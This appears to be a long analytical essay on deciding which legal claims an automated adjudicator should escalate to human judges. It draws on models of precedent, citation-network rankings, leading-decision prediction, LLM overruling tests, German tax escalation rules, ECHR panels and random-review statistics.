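Researchers in AI and law have tried to define, without appealing to purposes or principles, when a precedent settles a case. They describe each case by its factors, which are typical facts that favor one side. CATO, a system for trade-secret disputes, has thirteen factors for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). One favors a plaintiff who took measures to protect the secret.

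The philosopher John Horty proposed two models of how precedents bind later courts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes his result model, in which a precedent forces an outcome if no difference between the two cases makes the new one weaker for the side that won the earlier one. His reason model starts from the reason the earlier court gave. That reason may use only some of the factors that favored the winner, so a precedent can force more outcomes than under the result model.

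Suppose the tenant in the 1962 decision had two factors in her favor, undamaged walls and rent paid on time. The landlord also had two, no forwarding address and keys returned late. The court ruled for the landlord and gave the missing address as its only reason. Here are three new claims:

| Claim | Tenant's factors | Landlord's factors | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Undamaged walls | No address, late keys | Landlord must win | Landlord must win |
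| B | Undamaged walls, rent paid | No address | Not forced | Landlord must win |
| C | Undamaged walls, rent paid, landlord had her phone number | No address, late keys | Not forced | Not forced |

The tenant in claim A has a weaker case than the tenant who lost in 1962, so she must lose too. In claim B, the landlord's case is weaker than in 1962 because the tenant returned the keys on time, so the result model leaves the outcome open. Under the reason model, the tenant must still lose, because the 1962 court held that a missing address alone outweighed undamaged walls and paid rent. Claim C contains a reason to rule for the tenant that no court has weighed against a missing address, so a judge may distinguish the 1962 decision.

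The obvious routing rule is to automate forced cases and escalate the rest. It would send claim C to a judge, as the tenant needs, only if someone has put the phone number on the list of factors. Factors are facts with recognised legal significance. Every trial court so far has treated phone numbers as irrelevant, so a list drawn from their decisions would leave the phone number out. Claim C would then have exactly the same factors as the 1962 case, and the landlord would have to win.

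A case squarely under *Plessy* would be forced for the same reason. Topeka's schools were closer to equal in 1951 than when Raoul Reynolds's father sued, so judged by factors such as "worse building", the parents in *Brown* had a weaker case than his, which had failed. Their evidence that segregation itself harmed children could have been a new factor, but language in *Plessy* contradicted it, so a lawyer listing factors at the time would have had little reason to include it.

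*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a new decision as respecting precedent only if adding it keeps the collection of cases consistent. *Brown v. Board of Education* would fail this test because it conflicts with older cases. A program using this test would treat an overruling as a mistake until someone removed the older cases.

A collection can also become inconsistent because courts have applied the law unevenly. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and a later plaintiff with a stronger claim loses. The two precedents then support opposite outcomes in a third case, which can't be decided on its facts alone. A router should escalate such a case. Finding these contradictions between past decisions is probably the best use of the method, because a confidence score might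 hide them by averaging.

*Landmarks in Case-Based Reasoning*, by van Woerkom, Grossi, Prakken and Verheij, also uses the word "landmark". In a collection of cases described by factors, the natural landmarks are those whose outcomes no other case forces. In the result model, a court could delete claim A from its records without changing which outcomes are forced, because the 1962 decision already forces every outcome that claim A does. If it deleted the 1962 decision, some outcomes might become open again.

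A program could check at intake whether existing precedents determine the outcome of a new case, and so flag potential landmarks of this kind before anyone decides them. Many of the flagged cases would be unimportant, such as the first claim over a deposit paid in gold coins. Because the test detects gaps between precedents, it would also miss a case like *Brown*, in which the court contradicted precedents that already applied.

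Such gaps also tend to close. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) discusses a finding by Horty and Bench-Capon that merely following a precedent can change the law, because the new decision may bind courts in cases that were open before. But following a precedent never reverses an outcome that was already forced. As an automated adjudicator added its own decisions to the collection, it would have fewer reasons to escalate, even though the 1962 rule would not have changed.

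### Split votes in Strasbourg

A court could identify hard cases by looking for those on which judges disagree, instead of defining them in advance. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, tested how well the cases that divide judges match the cases a model finds difficult. They added the judges' votes to the collection of 11,000 Strasbourg cases used in the research on selective prediction, and paired each case with the Convention articles that the applicant said the state had violated. About 7 percent of the 17,604 pairs produced a split vote. In about 60 percent of the splits among seven judges, only one judge dissented.

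The researchers trained a legal language model of the BERT family to predict from the facts which of the alleged violations the court had found. Its F1 score was 69.3 on unanimous pairs and 53.7 on split ones. It clearly outperformed an otherwise identical model that was given no facts on unanimous pairs, but on average did no better on split pairs.

However, the model did not distinguish narrow splits from lone dissents. Among the 112 split pairs in the test set, the correlation between the model's difficulty and the degree of disagreement was only −0.068. With so few pairs, most of them involving a lone dissenter, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

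Xu and colleagues also wanted the model's probabilities to match the votes, so that a question on which judges split 4–3 would get a probability near 0.57. Training the model on vote shares instead of final outcomes barely improved the match on split pairs and lowered its F1 score there from 53.7 to 46.2. Ordinary recalibration, which made all the probabilities less extreme, cut the expected calibration error from about 24 points to 3, but it moved the probabilities further from the judges' votes over the whole test set. A court therefore can't assume that a score of 0.60 from a well-calibrated model means its judges would be divided.

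The most useful result for routing is that judges disagreed slightly less in the court's "key cases", the significant decisions it selects each year, than in other cases. The researchers had expected more disagreement because key cases often raise complex or new legal issues. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for a 6–1 vote and 0.68 for a 4–3 vote. The average was 0.48 for key cases and 0.50 for the others.

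Their explanation, which they attribute to legal experts, is that the court assigns the label after the decision and may prefer to promote cases on which its judges agreed, because promoting a controversial one would encourage future applicants to base arguments on the dissents. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

The comparison must cover only split votes, because the averages would be far below 0.5 if they included unanimous votes, which make up 93 percent of the pairs. It shows that when judges divide over a key case, they divide a little less evenly, but it doesn't show whether they divide less often. The printed p-value of 0.002 also doesn't match the reported test statistic, which implies about 0.014.

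Disagreement among judges seems a reasonable proxy for a case's difficulty under current law, since the model also did worse on the cases that divided them. It is a poor proxy for importance, because the House of Lords split 3–2 in *Donoghue* but the Supreme Court was unanimous in *Brown*. Judges also vote only after a case has been routed, so a router would have to predict their votes from the file.

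To get the data for such predictions, a state could have two judges separately decide the same sample of deposit claims. The judges would probably disagree about the dark photographs but not about the missing forwarding address.

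## Identifying which decisions changed the law

Having two judges decide the same sample of claims can show which claims are difficult. A detector meant to catch cases that change the law instead requires past cases labeled by whether they changed it, and nobody can assign that label on the day a claim arrives. Researchers therefore have to use imperfect substitutes.

| Label | Who assigns it | When | What it misses |
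|---|---|---|---|
| Later citations | Judges in later cases | Over years or decades | Recent decisions, and old ones that everyone takes for granted |
| Authority score | A program that analyses those citations | Whenever someone runs it | Founding decisions that judges cite only through a later case |
| Leading decision | The court itself | Within about a year | Changes that the court did not notice or want to promote |
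| Expert list | Legal editors and scholars | Often decades later | Changes in obscure areas of law |
| Press coverage | Newspaper editors | Within days | Technical changes with no obvious public effect |
| Recorded overruling | Legal researchers, from the court's own words | Soon after the decision | New doctrines and new distinctions |

### Counting citations

When a judge cites an earlier decision, that decision probably still matters to a live dispute. Scholars had counted such citations for decades before Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Network Analysis and the Law*, used a commercial citation index to map the complete citation network of the US Supreme Court, covering 26,681 majority opinions from 1791 to 2005. The average opinion received 9.1 citations from later majority opinions, the median was five, and the most cited opinion received 355. Leicht, Clarkson and colleagues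 (2007), in *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks*, found that about 10 percent of Supreme Court cases had never been cited by a later case.

A raw citation count gives a citation in a forgotten case the same weight as one in a famous case. Making each case's importance proportional to the total importance of the cases that cite it doesn't solve this, because every case ends up with an importance of zero. Cases cite only earlier cases, so nothing cites the newest one and its importance is zero. It then adds nothing to the importance of the cases it cites, and the zeros spread back through the whole network.

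Fowler and colleagues avoided this with a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had designed for web pages. Each case gets two scores:

authority score ∝ sum of the hub scores of the cases that cite it

hub score ∝ sum of the authority scores of the cases it cites

A case is a good authority if good hubs cite it, and a good hub if it cites good authorities. A new case can have a high hub score before anyone has cited it, so the cases it cites no longer score zero just because it has no citations of its own.

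### A four-case network

Suppose that in case F the state supreme court overrules its 1962 decision on forwarding addresses. A year later, case G cites F and adds a list of the ways a landlord can be expected to trace a tenant. Cases H and I use the list and cite only G. A program finds the scores by giving every case a hub score of 1 and then repeatedly applying the two formulas in turn.

| Round | Authority of F | Authority of G | Hub score of G | Hub score of H and of I |
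|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

F gets its authority only from G's hub score, and G gets its hub score only from F's authority, so both stay at 1. H and I raise G's authority, which raises their own hub scores. Only the relative sizes of the scores matter, so the program rescales them after each round, which shrinks F's authority to zero. F, the case that changed the law, ends up with the same authority as H and I, which no court has cited.

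PageRank, the method behind Google's original search rankings, rates F more highly. It models a reader who moves through the cases at random, either following a citation or jumping to any case in the network. F cites nothing, so the reader always jumps from there. If the two moves are equally likely elsewhere, the reader spends a third of the time at F, a third at G, and a sixth at each of the others.

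### European landmarks with low scores

The same thing happened to a real decision, *Von Colson* (1984). It is the foundation of "indirect effect", the principle that national courts should interpret national law in line with European Union law as far as possible. In *Characteristics of Precedent*, Derlén and Lindholm (2015) analysed a network of 8,891 judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. *Von Colson* was among the top ten by PageRank but 60th by authority score. They explain that authority scores put foundational cases at a disadvantage when courts build on them but don't often cite them directly. Still, a researcher who labelled the top 1 percent of cases by authority score as landmarks would have kept *Von Colson*.

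Some famous judgments seem to matter little as precedents by any citation measure. Derlén and Lindholm's earlier study, *Goodbye van Gend en Loos, Hello Bosman?* (2014), found this of *van Gend en Loos*, the 1963 judgment that let individuals rely on the European treaty in national courts. *Bosman*, a 1995 judgment about football transfers, was much more important as a precedent. Perhaps judges no longer need to cite *van Gend en Loos* because every lawyer accepts the principle it established.

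The court has also picked its own list of 50 landmark cases. *Selecting the cases that defined Europe* compared this list with cases that rank highly on citation measures and found that symbolic and historical cases were important in the court's choice. A detector trained on the court's list would therefore flag somewhat different cases from one trained on citations.

The American rankings are just as surprising, since *Brown*, *Gideon*, *Erie* and *Chevron* are all absent from the twenty highest authority scores that Fowler and colleagues computed for 2005. They may still rank high among the other 26,661 opinions. Most of the top twenty concern the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and religion. If the researchers had used only cases up to 1955, 19 of the top twenty would have concerned the federal power to regulate commerce. Leicht and colleagues found that the same leading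 cases tend to stay at the top for decades until a much younger group quickly replaces them, as happened around 1900, 1940 and 1970. Whether a case counts as a landmark therefore depends partly on the year for which the scores are computed.

*Whitney v. California* (1927), which the Supreme Court overruled in 1969, ranks twelfth. Fowler and colleagues chose not to separate approving citations from critical ones, because a case that judges criticise is still relevant to legal debate. That choice is sensible for measuring relevance, but it is a defect in a detector of doctrinal change, because the decision that made a bad rule and the decision that abolished it can both score highly.

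### Expert lists and front pages

Fowler and colleagues also tested whether other signs of importance predicted how often the Supreme Court would cite a decision in a given year, controlling for the decision's age and its citations in the previous year. Converted into ratios, their results imply that the Court cited decisions in the *Oxford Guide to Supreme Court Decisions* about 5.4 times as often as others. The ratio was 3.6 for decisions on a list from *Congressional Quarterly* and 1.8 for decisions that made the front page of the *New York Times*.

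This comparison favours the expert lists, because their editors published them in the late 1990s and could see which decisions judges had kept citing. The newspaper's editors had to choose as soon as the court ruled, and they also had to consider what would interest readers. In 1984 the natural way to report *Chevron* was as a story about air pollution.

### Predicting leading decisions in Switzerland

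The Swiss Federal Supreme Court publishes a small share of its rulings separately as leading decisions because they influence how courts interpret the law. In *From Citations to Criticality*, Stern, Kawamura and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict which rulings would become leading decisions. They wanted a triage system to help overloaded courts assign important cases to experienced judges or hear them sooner.

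Their dataset contains 138,531 cases from 2002 to 2023 in German, French and Italian. The first label records whether the court published the case as a leading decision. The second applies only to leading decisions and sorts them into four levels using this score:

score = number of citations × (year − 2002 + 1) / (2023 − 2002 + 1)

The fraction gives older decisions less weight. A decision from 2002 with 220 citations scores 10, while one from 2022 with 11 citations scores 10.5. This suits a court that wants to know which decisions matter now, but it would demote an old decision that changed the law and still governs hundreds of cases.

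Stern and colleagues trained 13 fairly small language models on cases up to 2015 and tested them on cases from 2018 to 2022. They also gave 1,000 cases from 2016 and 2017 to GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 without any training on the task. Each model read either the court's statement of the facts or its legal reasoning. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label:

| | Leading decision, from facts | Leading decision, from reasoning | Citation level, from facts | Citation level, from reasoning |
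|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Always the commonest label | 49.1 | 49.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Legal-Swiss Longformer | **58.1** | **70.8** | 21.4 | 17.4 |
| Legal-Swiss RoBERTa, large | 55.9 | 68.9 | **25.8** | 16.3 |
| SwissBERT | 56.9 | 67.3 | 25.7 | 23.0 |
| XLM-R, large | 56.4 | 67.9 | 24.4 | **29.1** |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

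The trained models all beat the two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, at recognising leading decisions, which Stern and colleagues take as evidence that large training sets still matter. Both chatbots are now several generations old, so this may no longer be true.

A score of 58.1 is less impressive than it sounds. Only 3.6 percent of the test cases were leading decisions, so a program that always answers "not leading" gets 49.1 while finding none of them. Suppose the best model flags exactly as many cases as there are leading decisions. Its score then implies that it finds about 19 percent of them from the facts and about 44 percent from the reasoning. (This is a rough conversion, because the published scores are averages over three languages and several training runs.)

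Even the best models barely beat random guessing at predicting citation levels. They did better on the cases from 2016 and 2017, where XLM-R scored 39.7 when predicting from the reasoning. Those cases were closer in time to the training data, but the researchers had also used them to decide when to stop training, which would raise the scores somewhat.

The gap between 58.1 and 70.8 matters most for routing. The court writes its reasoning after it has reached a decision. If it abandons an old rule, the reasoning will normally explain why, and a model can detect that explanation in the text. Such a model could help the court choose leading decisions at the end of the year, but a router has to act before any reasoning exists.

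Only the prediction from facts resembles intake, and even there the facts come from the finished ruling, so the court may have written them to fit the result, as in the Strasbourg cases. However, a real filing contains the parties' arguments, which might help a detector more than the court's polished summary. Stern and colleagues also admit that their task is "somewhat artificial", since publication and citations are only proxies for importance. The Strasbourg court, for instance, may prefer to promote cases on which its judges agreed.

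### Labelling overrulings automatically

A recorded overruling is a more direct label than a citation count. The *Constitution Annotated*, a reference work by the Congressional Research Service, lists the US Supreme Court's overrulings. Its compilers searched for decisions containing the word "overrule" and kept only those in which a majority explicitly overruled an earlier case. This makes the list reliable but narrow. *Carpenter* changed the law by distinguishing older cases and *Chevron* by announcing a new test, so neither would qualify. *Brown* is also hard to classify, because the Court rejected contrary "language" in *Plessy*, and a compiler has to decide whether that amounts to overruling it. An overruling can also be minor, as in *Hohn v. United States* (1998), which overruled a 1945 decision about which procedural rulings the Court could review.

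Most courts have no such list, so a language model that could compile one would be useful. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* tested this ability on 236 overruling decisions from the American list. In each of three tasks, the model received the full opinions, which had a median length of 17,607 words. In the first task, it had to name every case that the decision overruled. In the second, it had to confirm that the decision had overruled a particular earlier case. The third reversed the two cases and asked whether the earlier one had overruled the later one, which is impossible. The last two tasks also allowed the answer "unknown".

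| Model | Names the overruled cases | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

The models made three kinds of mistake when naming cases. Some answers were incomplete. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two decisions, but a model named only one. Other answers named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. The rest were invented, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered a question about a 1914 decision with a 1925 case that appears nowhere in the opinion. Models that made errors of this last kind could still reject most of the reversed claims, perhaps because that task requires only comparing two dates.

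Of the two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 confirmation questions, and a clerk labelling cases could check those by hand. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings, and nothing would flag those for a clerk to check. GPT-5 also named the overruled decisions correctly in 82 percent of cases since 1954 but in only 35 percent of those before 1882, so a training set it labelled would have too few early landmark decisions.

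The test does not measure how often a model reports an overruling that never happened, which is probably the mistake that would do the most damage to such a training set. Every decision in the test overruled something, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored 100 percent on the second task. Fewer than 1 percent of Supreme Court opinions are on the list, so if a model wrongly reported an overruling in 2 percent of the others, its false labels would outnumber the true ones. These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better, but someone would still need to test them on opinions that overrule nothing.

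### Detection from the filings alone

None of these studies tests whether a program can flag a law-changing case using only the documents that existed at filing. Fowler and colleagues measured what happened after each decision, the Swiss models used text from finished rulings, and the overruling test used opinions in which courts announced the change.

Fowler and colleagues included one signal available before the decision, the number of amicus briefs, which outsiders file to support one side or inform the court. A one-standard-deviation increase in briefs was associated with about 15 percent more citations a year from the Supreme Court. The signal is weak and appears too late for intake. It would also be useless for deposit claims, since no outside group files a brief about a tenant's $1,400 unless somebody has already recognised the case's wider importance.

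### One landmark in 10,000 cases

Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms in an ordinary court, because landmarks are so rare. Suppose that one case in 10,000 will change the law. The detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of landmarks, and a specificity of 95 percent, meaning that it correctly leaves 95 percent of ordinary cases alone. For every 10,000 cases:

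- landmarks flagged = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- ordinary cases flagged = 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

That is about 500 false alarms for each landmark in the docket, or about 556 for each landmark caught. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.99 percent to raise only one false alarm per landmark caught.

At the Swiss supreme court, where leading decisions are far more common, at 3.6 percent of cases, the same detector would raise only about 1.5 false alarms for each leading decision it caught. A vendor could truthfully advertise that result, but a small-claims court could learn almost nothing from it about how the detector would perform there. The actual Swiss models are much weaker. In a docket with one landmark per 10,000 cases, the best model that predicts from the facts would raise roughly 1,600 false alarms per landmark caught, assuming its estimated error rates stayed the same.

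This may be worth the cost. At $60 per review, 556 false alarms cost about $33,000, and correcting the 1962 rule was worth $6 million in the earlier example. But the money would be wasted if the reviewers only checked whether the machine had applied current law correctly, because they would find that it had in nearly every case, including the landmark.

### Missed opportunities

All six labels depend on a decision that somebody noticed. If a rule deserved to change and no court changed it, the cases under that rule look the same in the training data as cases under a perfectly good rule. For a file with features x, the chance that it carries a landmark label is:

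P(label | x) = P(deserved change | x) × P(court made the change | deserved change, x)

This assumes that every landmark decision improved the law, which is probably untrue. If the second factor were the same for every file, there would be too few labels, but a model could still rank cases correctly. In practice, the factor varies with whether the claimant has a lawyer, can afford an appeal and reaches sympathetic judges.

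Suppose 100 tenants have equally strong challenges to the 1962 rule. Ten have lawyers, and one of those ten takes her case to the supreme court and wins. The training data then contain one landmark case among the ten tenants with lawyers and none among the other ninety. A model would learn to rate claims as more important when the tenant has a lawyer, and would leave later claims from tenants without lawyers to the automated adjudicator.

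Researchers could recover some of the missing labels by working backwards from overrulings. After *Brown*, they could mark *Reynolds* as a missed opportunity, along with the other cases in which courts upheld school segregation. For each rule, they would need to choose a date from which to start marking cases, since the 1962 rule may have been reasonable until landlords had other ways to reach their tenants. This method also can't recover labels for cases that applied bad rules courts never overruled.

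Lawyers could instead read a random sample of ordinary files and label those in which the rule should be reconsidered. If such files are as rare as landmark decisions, the lawyers would have to read about a million to find 100. If the files are ten times as common, they would still have to read about 100,000. In either case, the labels would reflect what lawyers thought at the time.

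## Escalation rules already written into law

Several legal systems have written rules on which cases need a human, a bigger panel or a higher court. A clerk can check most of the triggers, such as what a claimant asked for. German tax law comes closest to automated adjudication, because it lets software issue the decision and lists the cases an official must handle.

### German tax assessments

*Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the German system, dates the rules to 1 January 2017. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets a tax office assess a return entirely by computer if there is no reason for an official to handle it personally. The Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany*, an official translation of the law as it stood in July 2017, gives four ways for a return to reach an official:

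| What brings in an official | Who sets it off | Section |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in the return's free-text field | The taxpayer | 150(7) and 155(4) |
| A flag from the risk filter | The software | 88(5) |
| An official's own selection | The official | 88(5) |
| A random draw | Nobody | 88(5) |

The risk filter is a program that checks each return for signs that the state might lose tax. It flags, for example, items that a taxpayer declares for the first time and figures that differ sharply from last year's, according to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the public auditor of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. These are simple tests of unfamiliarity that compare a return with the taxpayer's own past. The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020), another state auditor, found that the filter covered at most seven rental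 properties per return, so officials had to check any others without it. The auditor still concluded that the filter works in principle.

Tax offices must keep the filter's details secret if publishing them could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. A taxpayer therefore can't always find out why the software kept her return.

The free-text field is the most interesting trigger for the case of the tenant who left no forwarding address. The taxpayer enters whatever "in their view" calls for an official, and the software doesn't have to interpret or evaluate the reason. A similar box on a deposit claim would let the tenant write that her landlord had her phone number. It wouldn't help a tenant who doesn't know the rule can be challenged, and some people would fill it in only to get a human to read their claim.

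Officials never see a substantial share of tax returns. In Thuringia, one of the smaller states, computers alone assessed 202,156 employees' returns in 2025, about 38 percent of the total for that group, according to the Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*. They also assessed 31,230 returns, or 12 percent, from the self-employed, business owners, farmers and landlords.

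An official who reads the free-text field still has to apply the tax statute, even if the taxpayer argues that it is unconstitutional. The taxpayer can then file an objection and, after that, sue. Thuringia's tax offices received nearly 15,500 objections to property tax valuations and related notices in 2025, most of which raised constitutional doubts. Across all taxes, taxpayers filed 941 new suits that year, which the ministry says is 6 percent of the cases in which an office had ruled on an objection.

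German courts have a rule for reconsidering statutes. Under Article 100 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, a court that is convinced that a statute it must apply is unconstitutional has to pause the case and refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, the only court that can strike the statute down. The tenant needs a similar route for her 1962 precedent. But a judge must be convinced before making a referral, so somebody must first get the case in front of a judge.

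### What auditors found in the random sample

Section 88(5) requires tax offices to select "a sufficient number" of returns at random for comprehensive review. Rhineland-Palatinate cut the share it selects from 3 to 2 percent starting with the 2018 tax year, in line with the other states. With more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, 2 percent is about 26,000 returns.

The state's auditors examined 1,164 assessments at four tax offices, including 488 from the random draw. They found flaws in 293 of the 488, or 60 percent. They counted failures to check the facts as well as legal mistakes, so the 60 percent is not the share of wrong tax bills. On balance, the offices had set the tax on the 488 returns more than €175,000 too low, or about €360 per return.

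The more damaging finding is that officials checked the randomly selected returns no more widely or deeply than returns where they only had to deal with particular flags. In four out of five cases, they did not investigate what the taxpayer had declared. When figures looked doubtful, they did not make even simple checks, such as verifying the distance between home and work.

National working groups use these reviews to identify risks the filter misses. If an official skims a return and finds nothing, the return goes into the statistics as evidence that the filter correctly found no risk. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz therefore warned that the data were unreliable. The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of the returns before new training and were now correcting more of them.

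The problem also exists in Bavaria. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*, a document from the state's audit court (ORH), says that the handling of randomly selected cases needs clear improvement. The finance ministry told the ORH in November 2022 that it would not set up quality assurance teams for these cases, because there was no evidence across the states that such teams help. The auditors answered that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so nobody could have expected evidence from several states.

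A court that copied the German rule would need to specify what a reviewer must do with a randomly selected claim, and telling the reviewer to read the file again would probably not be enough.

### How Strasbourg sorts its cases

Human judges make every decision at the European Court of Human Rights. They sit in panels of four sizes, and the European Convention on Human Rights sets out which size of panel decides an application.

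| Panel | Judges | Cases it decides | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | Applications that are plainly inadmissible | The decision is final |
| Committee | 3 | Inadmissible applications, and those that well-established case-law answers | The decision is final |
| Chamber | 7 | The remaining applications | A party can ask for the Grand Chamber within three months |
| Grand Chamber | 17 | Serious questions of interpretation, and possible departures from earlier judgments | The judgment is final |

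"Well-established case-law" normally means a line of decisions that Chambers have applied consistently. A committee's three judges must also be unanimous. If one disagrees, the application is escalated to a Chamber, where a disagreement would only produce a split vote. Replacing the committee with three copies of one model would formally keep the unanimity rule but remove most of its value, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

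Article 30 of the European Convention on Human Rights comes closest to a rule for escalating cases that might overrule precedent. It lets a Chamber transfer a case to the Grand Chamber if the case raises a serious question of interpretation or if the result might conflict with an earlier judgment. The Court's procedural rules require the transfer when such a conflict is possible.

*Christine Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002) took this route. Goodwin, a transgender woman, complained that British law still treated her as male. The Court had rejected similar complaints in 1986, 1990 and 1998, so a detector that compared her facts with those of earlier cases would have found close matches. A Chamber passed the case to the Grand Chamber, which unanimously found that the United Kingdom had violated her rights.

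Unlike a novelty score, the test in Article 30 of the European Convention on Human Rights depends on whether the answer might conflict with earlier judgments, so a case can meet it even when the facts are familiar. But a judge has to be considering the new answer already, and an application that looks like a repeat of three failed ones, as Goodwin's did, may never reach a Chamber. An automated committee trained on the earlier judgments would have had no reason to send her case to one.

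### The three-judge court statute

*Brown* reached the Supreme Court under a rule that applied whether or not a case was novel. From 1910 to 1976, a federal statute barred a single district judge from blocking enforcement of a state law on the ground that it violated the US Constitution. A request for such an injunction had to go to three judges, at least one from a court of appeals. The losing side could then appeal directly to the Supreme Court, which had to rule on the appeal.

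Congress passed the statute to protect state laws from hasty judges, not to find landmark cases. It acted after *Ex parte Young* (1908), a dispute over Minnesota's railway rates, because many members objected that a single federal judge could suspend a state's laws.

The Topeka parents in *Brown v. Board of Education* got three judges and a direct appeal to the Supreme Court because they asked for an injunction against a Kansas statute on constitutional grounds. A clerk could have applied this rule by reading the request for relief on the last page of the complaint, without deciding whether the parents' argument was new or whether *Plessy* should be reconsidered.

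In *Briggs*, the South Carolina case, the plaintiffs first sued for equal facilities for Black children. Judge Waring encouraged their lawyer, Thurgood Marshall, to withdraw that suit and attack the segregation laws directly. The new suit involved the same schools and children, but it had to go to three judges because it challenged the laws themselves.

The rule had a narrow exception for settled law. In *Ex parte Poresky* (1933), the Supreme Court held that a single judge could dismiss a suit if earlier decisions plainly foreclosed the constitutional claim. A strict judge might have tried to dismiss the Topeka parents' suit this way by citing *Plessy*, although the two university decisions of 1950 would have made it hard to call the question settled. In *Bailey v. Patterson* (1962), the Court applied the exception against segregation laws, saying that those for public transport were so clearly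 invalid that a suit against them no longer needed three judges.

The statute had weaknesses as a detector of novel cases. It sent trucking companies' complaints about state regulations to three judges, just as it did *Brown*. Judges complained about the workload, and in 1976 Congress repealed the rule, keeping three-judge courts mainly for disputes over the drawing of electoral districts. The statute also didn't cover landmark cases that involved no request to block a state law, such as Donoghue's claim for damages from a manufacturer, Tompkins's claim for damages from a railroad, and Gideon's petition for release from prison.

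The tenant would fail the test too, since she wants $1,400 and the rule against her comes from a court. A state could write a version that covers her by sending any claim that asks a court to abandon a precedent to a judge who can refer the question to the supreme court. This would copy the better half of the old statute, the direct appeal to a court with the power to change the law. That was the part that mattered in Topeka, since the three judges considered *Plessy* binding.

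### Sorting by court staff

The federal courts of appeals now sort their cases mainly by how much attention each one needs. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a panel can skip oral argument only if all three judges agree that it is unnecessary because the appeal is frivolous, earlier decisions have authoritatively settled the main issue, or the written arguments are enough.

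In practice, court lawyers known as staff attorneys often make the first assessment. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, they read the briefs and weight each appeal by difficulty. A staff attorney presents the lightest appeals, each with a proposed disposition, to a screening panel of three judges. Any one of the judges can send an appeal to an ordinary panel instead.

That safeguard catches a mistake only if a judge notices it during a short presentation. An appeal that asks a court to reconsider settled law is also at a disadvantage, because judges can give an appeal less time when the law is "authoritatively settled." That would have applied to Raoul Reynolds's father's case in 1903, and to the tenant's case.

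The share of appeals that judges send back would be a poor measure of staff accuracy because it leaves out mistakes nobody caught. Researchers have instead looked at a later sorting decision, whether to publish the opinion. Courts generally publish opinions that add to the law and leave routine ones unpublished. Unpublished opinions have little or no force as precedent.

In *Stalking Secret Law* (2001), Deborah Merritt and James Brudney studied how courts choose which rulings to publish. They compared published and unpublished appeals rulings on unfair labor practices, most of them from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Keeping to one field of law made the cases easier to compare. Some of the unpublished rulings reversed the federal labor board or contained a dissent, so not all of them were routine. The chance of publication also varied by circuit.

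A reversal or a dissent doesn't prove that an opinion changed the law, since a court can reverse a board for an ordinary mistake. The finding is still a reason for caution about intake, because these judges had read the arguments and written the opinion before they decided how important it was, and a staff attorney or a router has to sort the case much earlier. Labor appeals also differ greatly from small claims, so the study can't provide an error rate for a deposit court.

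German tax officials had trouble with a similar task, sorting taxpayers into risk classes. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) found that the lack of clear criteria endangered equal treatment. The auditors also objected that officials had to look at the whole case to classify it, when the system was supposed to save them that work. A court that asked clerks to rate the "importance" of each new claim would probably have both problems.

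### How much random review can find

Unlike every other trigger, a random draw doesn't depend on anyone suspecting anything, so it can reveal what the filters, the staff and the litigants have all missed. How much it reveals depends on the sample size.

Suppose judges reread n claims, drawn at random from those the machine decided, and find none that should have gone to a human because the law needed reconsideration. If the true share of such claims is p, the chance of drawing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

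(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table below shows the results at $60 per review. The last column uses an assumed rate of one missed case per 10,000 claims, the same rate used earlier for landmarks.

| Claims reviewed, none found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Cost | Chance that the sample contains a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $18,000 | 3% |
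| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $180,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1.8 million | 95% |

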